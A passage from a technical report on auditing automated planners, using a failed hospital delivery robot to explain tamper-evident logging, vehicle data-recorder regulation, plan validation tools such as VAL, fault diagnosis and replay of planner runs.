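The outside copy matters more than the signature. An installer who has the private key can sign a new checkpoint that ends in 42, and an auditor who has only the installer's files will accept it. If someone else holds the first checkpoint, the two signed checkpoints will contradict each other. Someone with access to the log and the key can still rewrite the newest entries undetected until the recorder sends the next checkpoint, which gives them up to an hour if it sends one hourly.

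None of this shows that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. "Door open" was wrong, or at least out of date, and a hash chain would have preserved it. A chain also can't prove that the log is complete. If a member of staff pressed the stop button and the software never logged it, every hash would still be correct. An auditor could find the omission only by comparing the log with another source, such as the door controller's records or a corridor camera. If somebody destroys the log, the checkpoint proves that it existed but can't restore it.

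### What vehicle law requires

Lawmakers have written their most detailed recording rules for cars, where they distinguish two devices. An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of data about the car's motion around the time of a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the automation was doing. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, point out that an EDR typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so it may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The DSSAD is meant to cover those cases as well.

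The US doesn't require cars to have an EDR, although the NTSB cites an official estimate that 99.5 per cent of passenger vehicles of model year 2021 could record EDR data. If a car has one, a federal regulation, Part 563, sets out what it must record. An amendment of December 2024 lengthened the recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the frequency from 2 to 10 readings a second, but added nothing about automation.

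The European Union has required event data recorders (EDRs) in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The regulation, available on EUR-Lex, extends the requirement to buses and trucks from 7 January 2026. The EU's recorders also cover the status of safety systems such as automatic braking and lane-keeping, which the US National Transportation Safety Board believes would in effect capture partial automation too. However, the UN regulation that defines the EDR's contents, also on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. An investigator who wants to compare the recording with a phone log or a traffic camera therefore has to find the time of the crash elsewhere.

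UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, contains the first UN rules for a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The car must record each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or a minimal-risk manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry needs a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where appropriate, a reason, such as the driver's use of the brake. The car must also store its software version. When the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulation requires protection against manipulation, but national law governs access to the data and therefore how long they are kept. Germany, for instance, requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

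A broader regulation for fully automated driving, UN Regulation 185, is close to adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the rules and that they should enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

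The new DSSAD has a wider scope. Under the UN working group's guidance, summarised in the *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, it records time-stamped events and a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. In February 2026 the group approved definitions for the objects a car detects but could not agree on fire-resistant storage, according to its notes on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In April it agreed to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

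Detected objects are part of the car's model of the world, so recording them comes much closer to capturing the planner's inputs than an EDR does. An auditor could see, for example, that the car had detected a cyclist and braked late. Chen and Hynd expect the measurements to show what happened and how the system responded, but they don't mention the options the car rejected or how it scored them. Some cars may have no separate planning decision to record, because one neural network does everything from perception to steering. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in October Japan asked the UN experts to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, citing the difficulty of finding root causes after accidents.

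China already has a mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, which has applied to newly approved models with automated driving since 1 January 2026. It covers the vehicle's motion, the operation of the automated system, the surroundings, and the actions of the people in the car. The US helped write a global regulation parallel to the UN one, but each country decides through its own process whether to adopt it, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A country that decides against adoption only has to give its reasons in writing.

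### Logging under the EU AI Act

None of these rules apply to the hospital's robot, because it is not a car. The EU's AI Act could apply if the robot's planner counts as a high-risk system. For a machine of this kind, that generally means EU law requires an outside safety assessment of a product, and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it. A planner that only chooses between two corridors might well fall outside the definition.

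Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The article lists minimum log contents, such as the period of each use and the people who verified the result, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For a planner, a provider could therefore argue that a log of commands and errors is enough, while a regulator could argue that nobody can identify the planner's risks without its goal and believed state. The text supports the regulator's reading fairly well but doesn't settle the matter.

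Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, in this case the hospital. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the robot sends its logs straight to the installer's server and the hospital has no control over them, Article 26 does not require the hospital to keep them. A separate article gives authorities access to the provider's logs on a reasoned request, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not entitle a patient who received medicine late to see the logs.

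These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on AI system logging that became a formal draft in 2025, may make the requirements more concrete. It describes common logging capabilities and a shared way of structuring events, for use alongside a provider's risk management. It doesn't set a minimum record for planners, so an auditor who wants one would still have to ask for it in the contract.

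| Rule | What it captures | The planner's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Speed, braking and other crash data | No |
| EU rules on EDRs | The same, with the status of safety systems | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Who was in control, and why control changed | Only that certain manoeuvres began |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Control, motion, detected objects, images | Some of its inputs, and the resulting behaviour |
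| China's GB 44497-2024 | Motion, system operation, surroundings, people's actions | Some of its inputs, and the resulting behaviour |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Only if the provider logs it |

### Disputes over access

The NTSB's main concern about the BlueCruise data was the gaps in US law. It found that no federal rule requires a car to record whether partial automation was on or what it did, and that most of the useful information about the two crashes existed because Ford had chosen to record it. The NTSB first recommended such a requirement in 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. NHTSA had planned to consider adding data on partial automation to Part 563 but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB now recommends that NHTSA require new cars to record when the automation is available, when it engages or fails to engage, which alerts the driver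 receives, and any system faults. These records would show whether the driver or the automation was in control, but not why the software failed to respond to a stationary car.

In *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes Ford's reply that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's point about the findings is fair, but the lack of a recorded failure is weaker evidence in the San Antonio crash, where the main module recorded nothing. NHTSA said that it would review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to Shepardson.

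A manufacturer also can't preserve data about a crash it hasn't heard of. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes if automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. Tesla, whose cars automatically transmit much more data, accounts for 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total for partial automation up to December 2025. The NTSB attributes much of this difference to how companies find out about crashes, so the totals are a poor guide to whose system is safer. They also make a company that records crash data well look worse to the public than one that records little.

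In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether crash data existed at all. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have certain data from the crash. The plaintiffs then hired a forensic expert, who recovered the data. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data weren't there, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*.

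In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing among other things that suggestions it had hidden or lost data were irrelevant and highly prejudicial, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, an article openly critical of the company. In February 2026 she upheld the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026).

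Tesla has appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorney general of Florida, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce. Both briefs object to the punitive damages, and the coalition also objects to what it regards as a new duty to install non-standard safety features. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the award may change. For an auditor, the important fact is that Tesla's mistaken denial, whether honest or not, went uncorrected until the other side paid an expert to look. A checkpoint held by an outside party would have shown at once that a log existed.

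Regulators often receive the data, but the public may not. Nearly all of the 55 documents in NHTSA's investigation file on Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, a more capable successor to Autopilot, were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Tesla has also told the agency that limits in its data may have led it to report too few crashes. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in which federal filings listed Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records.

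The original reporting order let companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation software, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Few other fields matter as much to an auditor. Without the version, outsiders cannot tell whether two crashes involved the same software, so they cannot tell whether an update fixed the fault.

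### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some of this material secret, since a planner's cost function or full search trace may reveal years of engineering work. A competitor would probably gain much less from learning that version 12 was running when a robot stopped at a door. A reasonable rule would give official investigators everything, under a duty of confidentiality, and make at least the version, the conditions and the sequence of events public. But without full access themselves, researchers and injured people would have to rely on an agency that may be slow or short of staff.

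Manufacturers also object to the cost. CLEPA, the association of European car-part suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive recording requirements would needlessly inflate the cost of cloud storage. This is a good argument against storing every camera image indefinitely, but a weak one against logging the goal, the software version and the chosen plan, which take up very little space.

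Privacy is the more serious objection. A car's record can show where somebody went and what they were doing at the wheel, and a hospital robot's cameras will film patients. US law therefore treats EDR data as the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. Under the draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, DSSAD data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. The vehicle itself must also be able to display when automation switched on and off, but data protection law may restrict access to the exact times.

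A hospital can reduce the conflict by storing the planner's facts separately from the images. An entry such as "Door open, sensor reading of 13:51:00" identifies no patient, and an auditor can follow most of the failed delivery without the images. The hospital can also protect the images against tampering without showing them to anyone, because a checkpoint contains only the number of entries and a hash. The recorder should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, since an outsider could otherwise guess a short entry and check whether its hash matches. The images can then stay in the hospital until an authorized investigator requests them.

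## Checking the plan against its model and against what happened

Once the auditor has a trustworthy record, the plan is the easiest part of it to check. The auditor can do this without a robot or witnesses, and quickly settle whether there is still reason to suspect the planner's search.

### Validating the plan on paper

A plan validator is a program that takes the domain model, initial state, goal and plan from the record and checks the plan. It starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, testing whether the current state contains all of each action's preconditions. If so, it applies the action's effects and adds the action's cost to a running total. If not, the plan is invalid at that step. After the last action, the validator tests whether the final state contains the goal.

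| Step | Preconditions | Hold? | State afterwards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Robot at pharmacy; door open | 0 |
| 1. Pick up medicine | Robot at pharmacy | Yes | Robot at pharmacy; robot has medicine; door open | 1 |
| 2. Move to corridor | Robot at pharmacy | Yes | Robot in corridor; robot has medicine; door open | 3 |
| 3. Go through door | Robot in corridor; door open | Yes | Robot in ward; robot has medicine; door open | 5 |
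| 4. Deliver | Robot in ward; robot has medicine | Yes | Robot in ward; medicine delivered; door open | 6 |

The last state contains "medicine delivered", so the plan is valid, and its cost matches the 6 in the record. Dold and colleagues treat a plan as its own certificate of correctness, because anyone with the model can repeat this check. Proving that no other plan costs less than 6 requires a separate optimality certificate.

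The robot failed even though its plan was valid, which narrows the audit considerably. The planner used each action only where the model permits it, so the auditor can stop looking for an illegal step in the search. The fault could still lie in the domain model, the believed state, the executive or the outside world. It could also lie in the goal, since a flawless plan for the wrong ward would be valid too. If the plan had been invalid, the auditor would suspect the search, but should first confirm that the planner loaded version 12 of the model, because a plan that is valid under one version can be invalid under the next. An error in the plan also can't explain why the robot stopped if the robot never reached that step.

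Checking a plan is much less work than producing one, because the validator goes through one plan once while the planner searches among many. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, relied on this difference when they built a plan checker for Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft launched in 1998 with a planner on board. They checked the plans from thousands of test cases against hundreds of flight rules, and a typical plan took about two minutes.

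The validator uses the same domain model as the planner, so it can't detect what the model leaves out. If the ward door needs a badge and the model lacks that rule, the plan will still pass. Feather and Smith describe a partial remedy. The planner's constraint language was restrictive, so engineers sometimes had to split one simple requirement into several constraints. The checker's language was more flexible, and Smith could often write the original requirement as a single query and test the plans against that too. A plan that satisfied all the constraints but failed the query could then reveal an error in how the requirement had been split. A hospital could do something similar by writing its own short list of rules about doors and wards, without copying them from the installer's model.

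In addition to a pass or fail result, the Deep Space 1 testers wanted the reason each constraint held and a list of the constraints that a plan had exercised. A plan in which the engine never fires satisfies every rule about firing the engine, but it is no evidence that the planner handles those rules correctly.

### Time, quantities and errors in the validator

In the delivery model, every action is instantaneous and no battery runs down. Most real plans need a validator that can handle both action durations and battery use, and the usual choice is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first developed VAL for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans.

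An action with a duration can have conditions that apply at its start, at its end or throughout. "Go through door" might take 20 seconds and need the door to stay open the whole time. VAL replaces such an action with two instantaneous ones, for the start and the end, and checks the lasting condition after anything that happens in between. If the plan also has a cleaning machine shut the door after 10 seconds, the check fails. VAL also rejects plans in which two simultaneous actions interfere, such as when one deletes a fact the other needs.

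Quantities that change continuously are harder. The charge in a battery depends on everything that draws or supplies power, so VAL may have to solve a system of differential equations to find its value at a given moment. It then has to show that the charge stays above the minimum throughout, and checking the start and the end isn't enough. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires

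*t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for every *t* between 0 and 3.

The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but at *t* = 1 it is −1. VAL therefore looks for where the expression crosses zero. In planning operations for Beagle 2, a British Mars lander, this kind of check could show that overlapping activities would take the battery below its minimum early in a plan, even though the charge recovered later.

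Some of VAL's options are useful in an audit. If a precondition fails, VAL can report which facts would have to change. For the delivery plan without "door open" in the initial state, VAL would advise making "door open" true, which shows the auditor which fact the plan depended on. According to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, the tool's home page, VAL can also continue after a failed precondition, so the auditor sees later errors. It accepts facts that change at a known time, such as a shop that opens at 8 and closes at 17. An auditor who suspects that the door shut at 14:03:00 can enter that as a timed fact, give each action its time from the log, and confirm that the plan then fails when the robot reaches the door at 14:03:41.

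When a lasting condition is too complex to verify, the user can also tell VAL to assume that it holds. A plan that passes this check is valid only if the assumption is true, so the auditor has to know which options the user chose.

A validator is also software and can have errors of its own. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, argued that VAL's many optimisations make it hard to see whether the program matches the definition of a valid plan. INVAL, another validator, follows the definition more closely but runs much more slowly. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote the definition in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their validator accepts a plan exactly when the definition does. By their rough count, their version of the definition took 50 lines, compared with 163 in INVAL and 224 in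 VAL.

They then ran all three validators on plans from past competitions. The verdicts differed mainly because VAL crashed on 111 of the problems. However, they also constructed examples in which VAL accepted incorrect plans. VAL could confuse the fact "P OA OB" with "P O AOB", which is identical once the spaces are removed. It also sometimes rejected a valid plan that included an action without preconditions, and INVAL could run forever on a model whose object types referred to each other in a circle.

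For an auditor, wrongly accepting a plan is a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting one, because it can hide a fault in the planner's search. The competition results suggest that this is rare with ordinary models. But hospitals use many similar names, such as "ward 1" and "ward 11", so it is worth running a second validator, which takes seconds. formplan's *PDDL Plan Validator* offers the verified programs for download.

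In plans with timed actions, VAL treats actions as simultaneous if their times differ by less than a tolerance, 0.01 by default. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, point out that VAL can reject a valid plan if the tolerance is too large. They built a verified validator that uses exact fractions and needs no tolerance. On plans from two planners for the 2014 competition's problems, its verdicts always matched VAL's. It was slower but never took more than a second. In both verified validators, the proof does not cover the parser, which reads the files, so a misread model could still lead to a wrong verdict.

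None of these programs can help when the planner reports that no plan exists, because there is nothing to validate. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) found in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* that a leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no solution of a certain length. If the delivery robot had stayed in the pharmacy because its planner found no route, the auditor would need a proof that no route existed. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends this kind of proof to problems in which actions have durations.

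### Finding the divergence

Validation also produces the predicted state after every step. The auditor then compares these states with the observed ones, which should reveal the divergence.

| After step | Predicted | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot at pharmacy; robot has medicine; door open | Robot at pharmacy; robot has medicine; door open (reading of 13:51:00) | None |
| 2 | Robot in corridor; robot has medicine; door open | Robot in corridor; robot has medicine; door open (reading of 13:51:00) | None |
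| 3 | Robot in ward; robot has medicine; door open | Robot in corridor; robot has medicine; door shut (laser scanner) | Position and door |

The divergence is at step 3. The agreement about the door after steps 1 and 2 is not evidence that the door matched the plan, because the "observed" fact is the same 13:51:00 reading that the planner used. The same problem arises in systems that write an action's modelled effects into the stored state without sensing them. An auditor should mark such facts as unknown. The table then supports a weaker finding, that the door stopped matching the plan at some time between 13:51:00 and 14:04:41.

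A strict comparison can also flag differences that don't affect the rest of the plan. Suppose the robot had reached the ward and somebody had shut the door behind it. The predicted state would contain "door open" and the observed state would not, but nothing in the rest of the plan depends on the door being open. Both the executive and the auditor need a way to ignore such differences.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, solved this problem with a triangle table. Each row of the table is for an action, with a last row for the goal, and each column shows where a fact comes from. Their version also lists facts that no later action uses and marks the needed ones. With only the needed facts, the table for the delivery plan contains the same links as its goal structure, arranged by step:

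| Needed for | Initial state | Pick up | Move | Go through door | Deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up | Robot at pharmacy | | | | |
| 2. Move | Robot at pharmacy | | | | |
| 3. Go through door | Door open | | Robot in corridor | | |
| 4. Deliver | | Robot has medicine | | Robot in ward | |
| 5. Goal | | | | | Medicine delivered |

The facts the plan still needs before step 3 are in row 3 and the rows below it, in the columns for the initial state and the actions already done. That rectangle, which Fikes and colleagues call the third kernel, contains "door open", "robot in corridor" and "robot has medicine". If all its facts are true and the remaining actions have their modelled effects, the rest of the plan will reach the goal. The fourth kernel contains only "robot in ward" and "robot has medicine", so a door that shuts behind the robot is harmless.

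The kernels also follow from a simple rule, which Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gave for an earlier version of the system. Start with the goal and work backwards. For each action, take the next kernel, remove the facts that the action adds, and put in the action's preconditions:

K*ᵢ* = (K*ᵢ*₊₁ \ add(*aᵢ*)) ∪ pre(*aᵢ*).

This way of reasoning backwards, called regression, is still used. In the blog post *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, which takes its title from the 1972 paper, dillonzchen reports that a 2026 conference paper used regression to learn policies that outperform the best existing planning methods.

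The executive, PLANEX, looked for the highest-numbered kernel whose facts were all true and carried out the action that came next. It could therefore skip a step whose purpose something else had already achieved, or repeat a step that hadn't worked. If there was no such kernel, it triggered replanning.

Fikes illustrated this with a scenario much like the failed delivery. A robot has to push three boxes together, but its model shows a closed door as open and has one box in the wrong place. When the robot discovers that this box is already next to another, PLANEX skips the push that would have brought them together. The robot then drives to the door, finds it closed and corrects the model. No kernel is true any more, so the planner finds a route through two other doors. Once the final box is in the right room, the robot returns to the last step of the original plan. Fikes was describing how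 the system was expected to behave, not reporting an actual run, but the delivery robot has everything the method requires.

At 14:04:41 the delivery robot was in the corridor with the medicine, in front of a shut door. None of the five kernels was true. An executive with PLANEX's rule would have requested replanning despite the time-out and taken the detour. But the rule would not have prevented the trip to the door, because at 14:03:41 the stored state still contained "door open" and the third kernel appeared to be true.

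A kernel covers only what this plan needs to reach its goal. A shut door behind the robot may still matter for the trip back, and a spill on the corridor floor may matter a great deal to people who walk there.

### Diagnosing the stop

The auditor now knows that the plan was valid and that the trouble became visible at step 3. There are still at least three possible causes:

- **Late closing.** The door was open when the planner ran at 14:02:00, and somebody shut it before the robot tried to go through at 14:03:41.
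- **Wrong door information.** The door was already shut at 14:02:00, and the sensor's reading was mistaken or out of date.
- **Drive failure.** The door was open at 14:03:41, but the robot's wheels did not move it.

The laser scanner's observation of a shut door does not rule out a drive failure, because the scan is from 14:04:41, a minute after the command. The robot could have stood still in front of an open door until somebody closed it.

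Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave a precise definition of what counts as an explanation in such a case. It uses a description of how the system normally behaves (SD), a list of components (COMPONENTS) and the observations (OBS). AB(*c*) means that component *c* is abnormal, and ¬AB(*c*) means that it is working as it should. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which

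SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(*c*) : *c* ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(*c*) : *c* ∈ COMPONENTS \ Δ}

is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. In other words, if we assume that the components in Δ are faulty and all the others are fine, the observations no longer contradict the description. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of Δ would do.

Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1 it should output a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, but it outputs 1 and 0. There are three diagnoses. Either the first exclusive-or gate is faulty, or the second is faulty together with one of two other gates. The pairs count as diagnoses even though a single faulty gate would also explain the error, because neither gate in a pair explains it alone. Measuring the output of the first exclusive-or gate, which should be 1, narrows the diagnoses considerably. If it is 0, that gate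 is faulty, and if it is 1, the fault must involve the second exclusive-or gate.

For the delivery robot, the components are the door sensor, the doorway and the drive. The doorway isn't a component in the usual sense, but the definition works for any assumption that the auditor is willing to give up, including the assumption that nobody touches the door. The system description needs three rules:

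1. If the door sensor's information is right, the door is open at 14:02:00.
2. If the door is open at 14:02:00 and the doorway is normal, the door is still open at 14:03:41.
3. If the door is open at 14:03:41 and the drive is normal, the robot is in the ward by 14:04:41.

The robot was in the corridor at 14:04:41, so the sensor, the doorway and the drive can't all have been normal. Reiter calls such a group a conflict set, and he proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict set. Here the only minimal conflict set has these three members, so the record allows three diagnoses: the sensor, the doorway or the drive.

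An auditor might still reasonably doubt the drive failure. The drive had just brought the robot into the corridor, and it would have had to break down in the second or so between two commands. Reiter's definition can't reflect this because it has no probabilities. Livingstone, a NASA diagnosis program that flew on Deep Space 1, does consider likelihood. According to Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, it compares the spacecraft's predicted state with the sensor readings and, if they disagree, searches for the most likely combination of component states that fits. Relying on the most likely explanation is sensible for a spacecraft that has to act at once. An inquiry that may end in blame has more time, and it would need failure rates for doors, sensors and wheel motors that a hospital probably doesn't have.

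The auditor could tell a drive failure from a shut door if the robot had logged both the power sent to its motors and the rotation of its wheels. A drive failure would appear as power without rotation, while with a shut door the wheels would turn until the robot came up against the door and stopped. Logging only the rotation would be less useful, because the wheels also don't turn when safety software keeps the motors from starting. Wheels can also spin on a wet floor without moving the robot, so the auditor would want to compare the wheel log with the position tracking.

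If the wheel log shows that the drive worked, the minimal conflict set shrinks to the sensor and the doorway. More data about the robot's movements can't separate these two, because in both cases the robot drove up to a shut door. The auditor needs a second observation of the door that has a reliable time and doesn't depend on the suspect sensor, such as a log in the door's own controller. If that log shows that the door closed at 13:56:00, the planner worked from wrong information. If it shows 14:03:10, the information was right at the time of planning and the door closed while the robot was on its way.

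| Cause | Existing record | Wheel log after 14:03:41 | Independent door log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late closing | Reading "open"; command timed out; door shut at 14:04:41 | Wheels turn, then stop at the door | Door closes between 14:02:00 and 14:03:41 |
| Wrong door information | The same | The same as for late closing | Door already shut at 14:02:00 |
| Drive failure | The same | Motors have power, wheels don't turn | Door still open at 14:03:41 |

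The second observation has to be independent of the first. If the controller and the sensor both get their information from the same switch, a stuck switch will produce two matching records that are both wrong. The clocks also have to agree closely enough to show whether the door closed before or after 14:02:00.

Reiter's definition has two weaknesses that matter here. It prefers minimal sets, so it leaves out possible combinations such as a wrong door reading together with a failed drive. A hospital that replaced only the sensor might see the robot stop again the next day. The definition also lets an abnormal component behave in any way. If the real cause was a badge lock missing from the description, the auditor would still get three diagnoses, all of them wrong.

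Software that lists the diagnoses can also have errors. Smith, Wilkerson and a co-author found that Reiter's published algorithm sometimes misses a diagnosis, and they corrected it.

### Testing the record before anything fails

The auditor can't tell from the existing record which of the three causes was responsible, because all three would have left the same entries. This ambiguity is a property of the system and its log, so engineers can check for it before the robot makes its first delivery.

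The property they want is diagnosability. Sampath and colleagues (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, treat a system as something that produces a sequence of events, some of which the record captures and some of which it doesn't. A fault is an event that the record doesn't capture, and diagnosis means inferring it from the others. In earlier work they had defined when this is possible. Let P(*w*) be what is left of a run *w* after deleting every event that the record misses. A fault *f* is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, for every run *s* that ends with *f* and every continuation *t* of at least *n* events,

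every run *w* with P(*w*) = P(*st*) also contains *f*.

When a fault occurs, the auditor may have to wait for the evidence, but after at most *n* further events, every run that fits the record includes that fault.

The delivery robot fails this test. The door could close at 13:56:00 in one run and at 14:03:10 in another. The door sensor sends no new reading in either run, so P removes the closing from both. The request, the plan, the three commands, the time-out and the laser scan are the same. A run with a late closing therefore matches one without it, and no value of *n* changes that, because later events will also look the same.

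A fault is harder to diagnose when the robot has stopped. Sampath and colleagues studied faults that change a system's status without necessarily halting it, and their definition relies on further events, which a stopped robot may not produce. A designer can create such events by having the executive run a short test after every time-out, such as reversing 10 centimetres and logging whether the wheels turned. For the failed delivery, this test would have provided evidence about the drive within seconds. It would not have helped with the door, which had already closed.

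Engineers can search for such problems automatically. Pecheur calls two runs a critical pair if they have the same inputs and outputs but differ in something the diagnosis has to distinguish. A fault condition is diagnosable if no critical pair exists. To look for one, engineers run two copies of the system's model side by side and require both to produce the same observations. They then use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to check whether one copy can contain the fault while the other doesn't. If so, the model checker returns the two runs, and the engineers can see which additional observation would tell them apart.

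Pecheur and colleagues did this with models written for Livingstone and could analyse large models of space transportation systems within seconds. In related work, they checked the correctness of a Livingstone model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars. The model had about 10⁵⁵ states and the check took minutes, but every state was at most three transitions from the start. A robot that makes deliveries all day goes through much longer sequences, so its designers can't assume the search will be as fast.

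For the delivery robot, the model checker would return the runs with closing times of 13:56:00 and 14:03:10, and the installer could remove this pair by adding the door controller's log to the record. The checker might then return another pair. In one run the sensor misreads a shut door at 13:51:00, and in the other it correctly reads an open door that somebody shuts five minutes later. The hospital would want to know which one happened, because a faulty sensor needs replacing, while an old reading means the planner needs a limit on the age of the facts it uses. To separate these runs, the door controller's log has to go back to 13:51:00, eleven minutes before the planner ran.

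## Running the planner again to reproduce the failure

Plan validation showed that the delivery plan was legal, but not that the planner would choose it given the recorded inputs. The auditor can test whether it would by replay, which means running the same software again on those inputs. For the failed delivery, the auditor loads build 3.4 of the planner and version 12 of the domain model, enters the other recorded inputs, and compares the result with the plan saved at 14:02:00.

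If the replayed plan matches the original, the record contains what the planner needed to produce it, and engineers can repeat the search. A match doesn't show that the inputs were true, because the replay uses the same recorded inputs, such as "door open". If the plans differ, the record may be incomplete or altered, or the software may produce different plans from the same inputs.

### What replay needs

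A planner returns the same plan if it starts from the same inputs and performs the same computation in the same order, but several things can prevent this.

| What differs | How it could happen in the hospital | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded input | The planner also read a list of closed corridors that nobody logged | Save every file and message the planner reads |
| Random tie-breaking | Two doors lead to the ward at the same cost | Save the seed |
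| Time limit | Other software was slowing the processor down | Log how far the search got |
| Concurrent threads | Two parts of the search finished in a different order | Search in a single thread, or log the order |
| Software | The installer has updated the planner since the failure | Archive each build with the libraries it uses |

A saved seed may not reproduce the failure if the planner uses several threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer runs alongside each other, switching between them many times a second. The seed fixes the random numbers and their order, but if two threads take numbers from the same generator, the number that went to the first thread in the hospital may go to the second in the replay.

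Suppose that on another day the door is open but the robot still takes the detour. Its planner searches a full map of the hospital and returns the best plan it has found within 10 seconds. It finds the detour after examining 1,500 states and the route through the door after 4,000. Normally it examines 1,000 states a second, but that morning the camera software is using most of the processor, so the planner examines only 200.

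| Run | States examined within 10 seconds | Plan returned |
|---|---|---|
| In the hospital, under heavy load | 2,000 | Detour, cost 9 |
| Replay on an idle computer | 10,000 | Door, cost 6 |

An auditor who compares only the two plans might wrongly suspect a planner error or a tampered record. The entry for the time limit should prevent this, because it would show that the search had not finished. If the planner also logged the number of states it examined, the auditor can replace the 10-second limit with a limit of 2,000 states. A single-threaded planner will then return the detour on a computer of any speed. The search did finish in the failed delivery, so processor load can't have caused the planner to choose the door.

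### The Remote Agent Experiment

In May 1999, NASA let the planner on Deep Space 1 control the spacecraft, and within a day NASA engineers had encountered an unnoticed difference in the inputs and a thread-timing fault. The software, called Remote Agent, combined the planner with an executive and the diagnosis program Livingstone. Operators gave it goals, such as taking pictures of asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and it worked out the commands.

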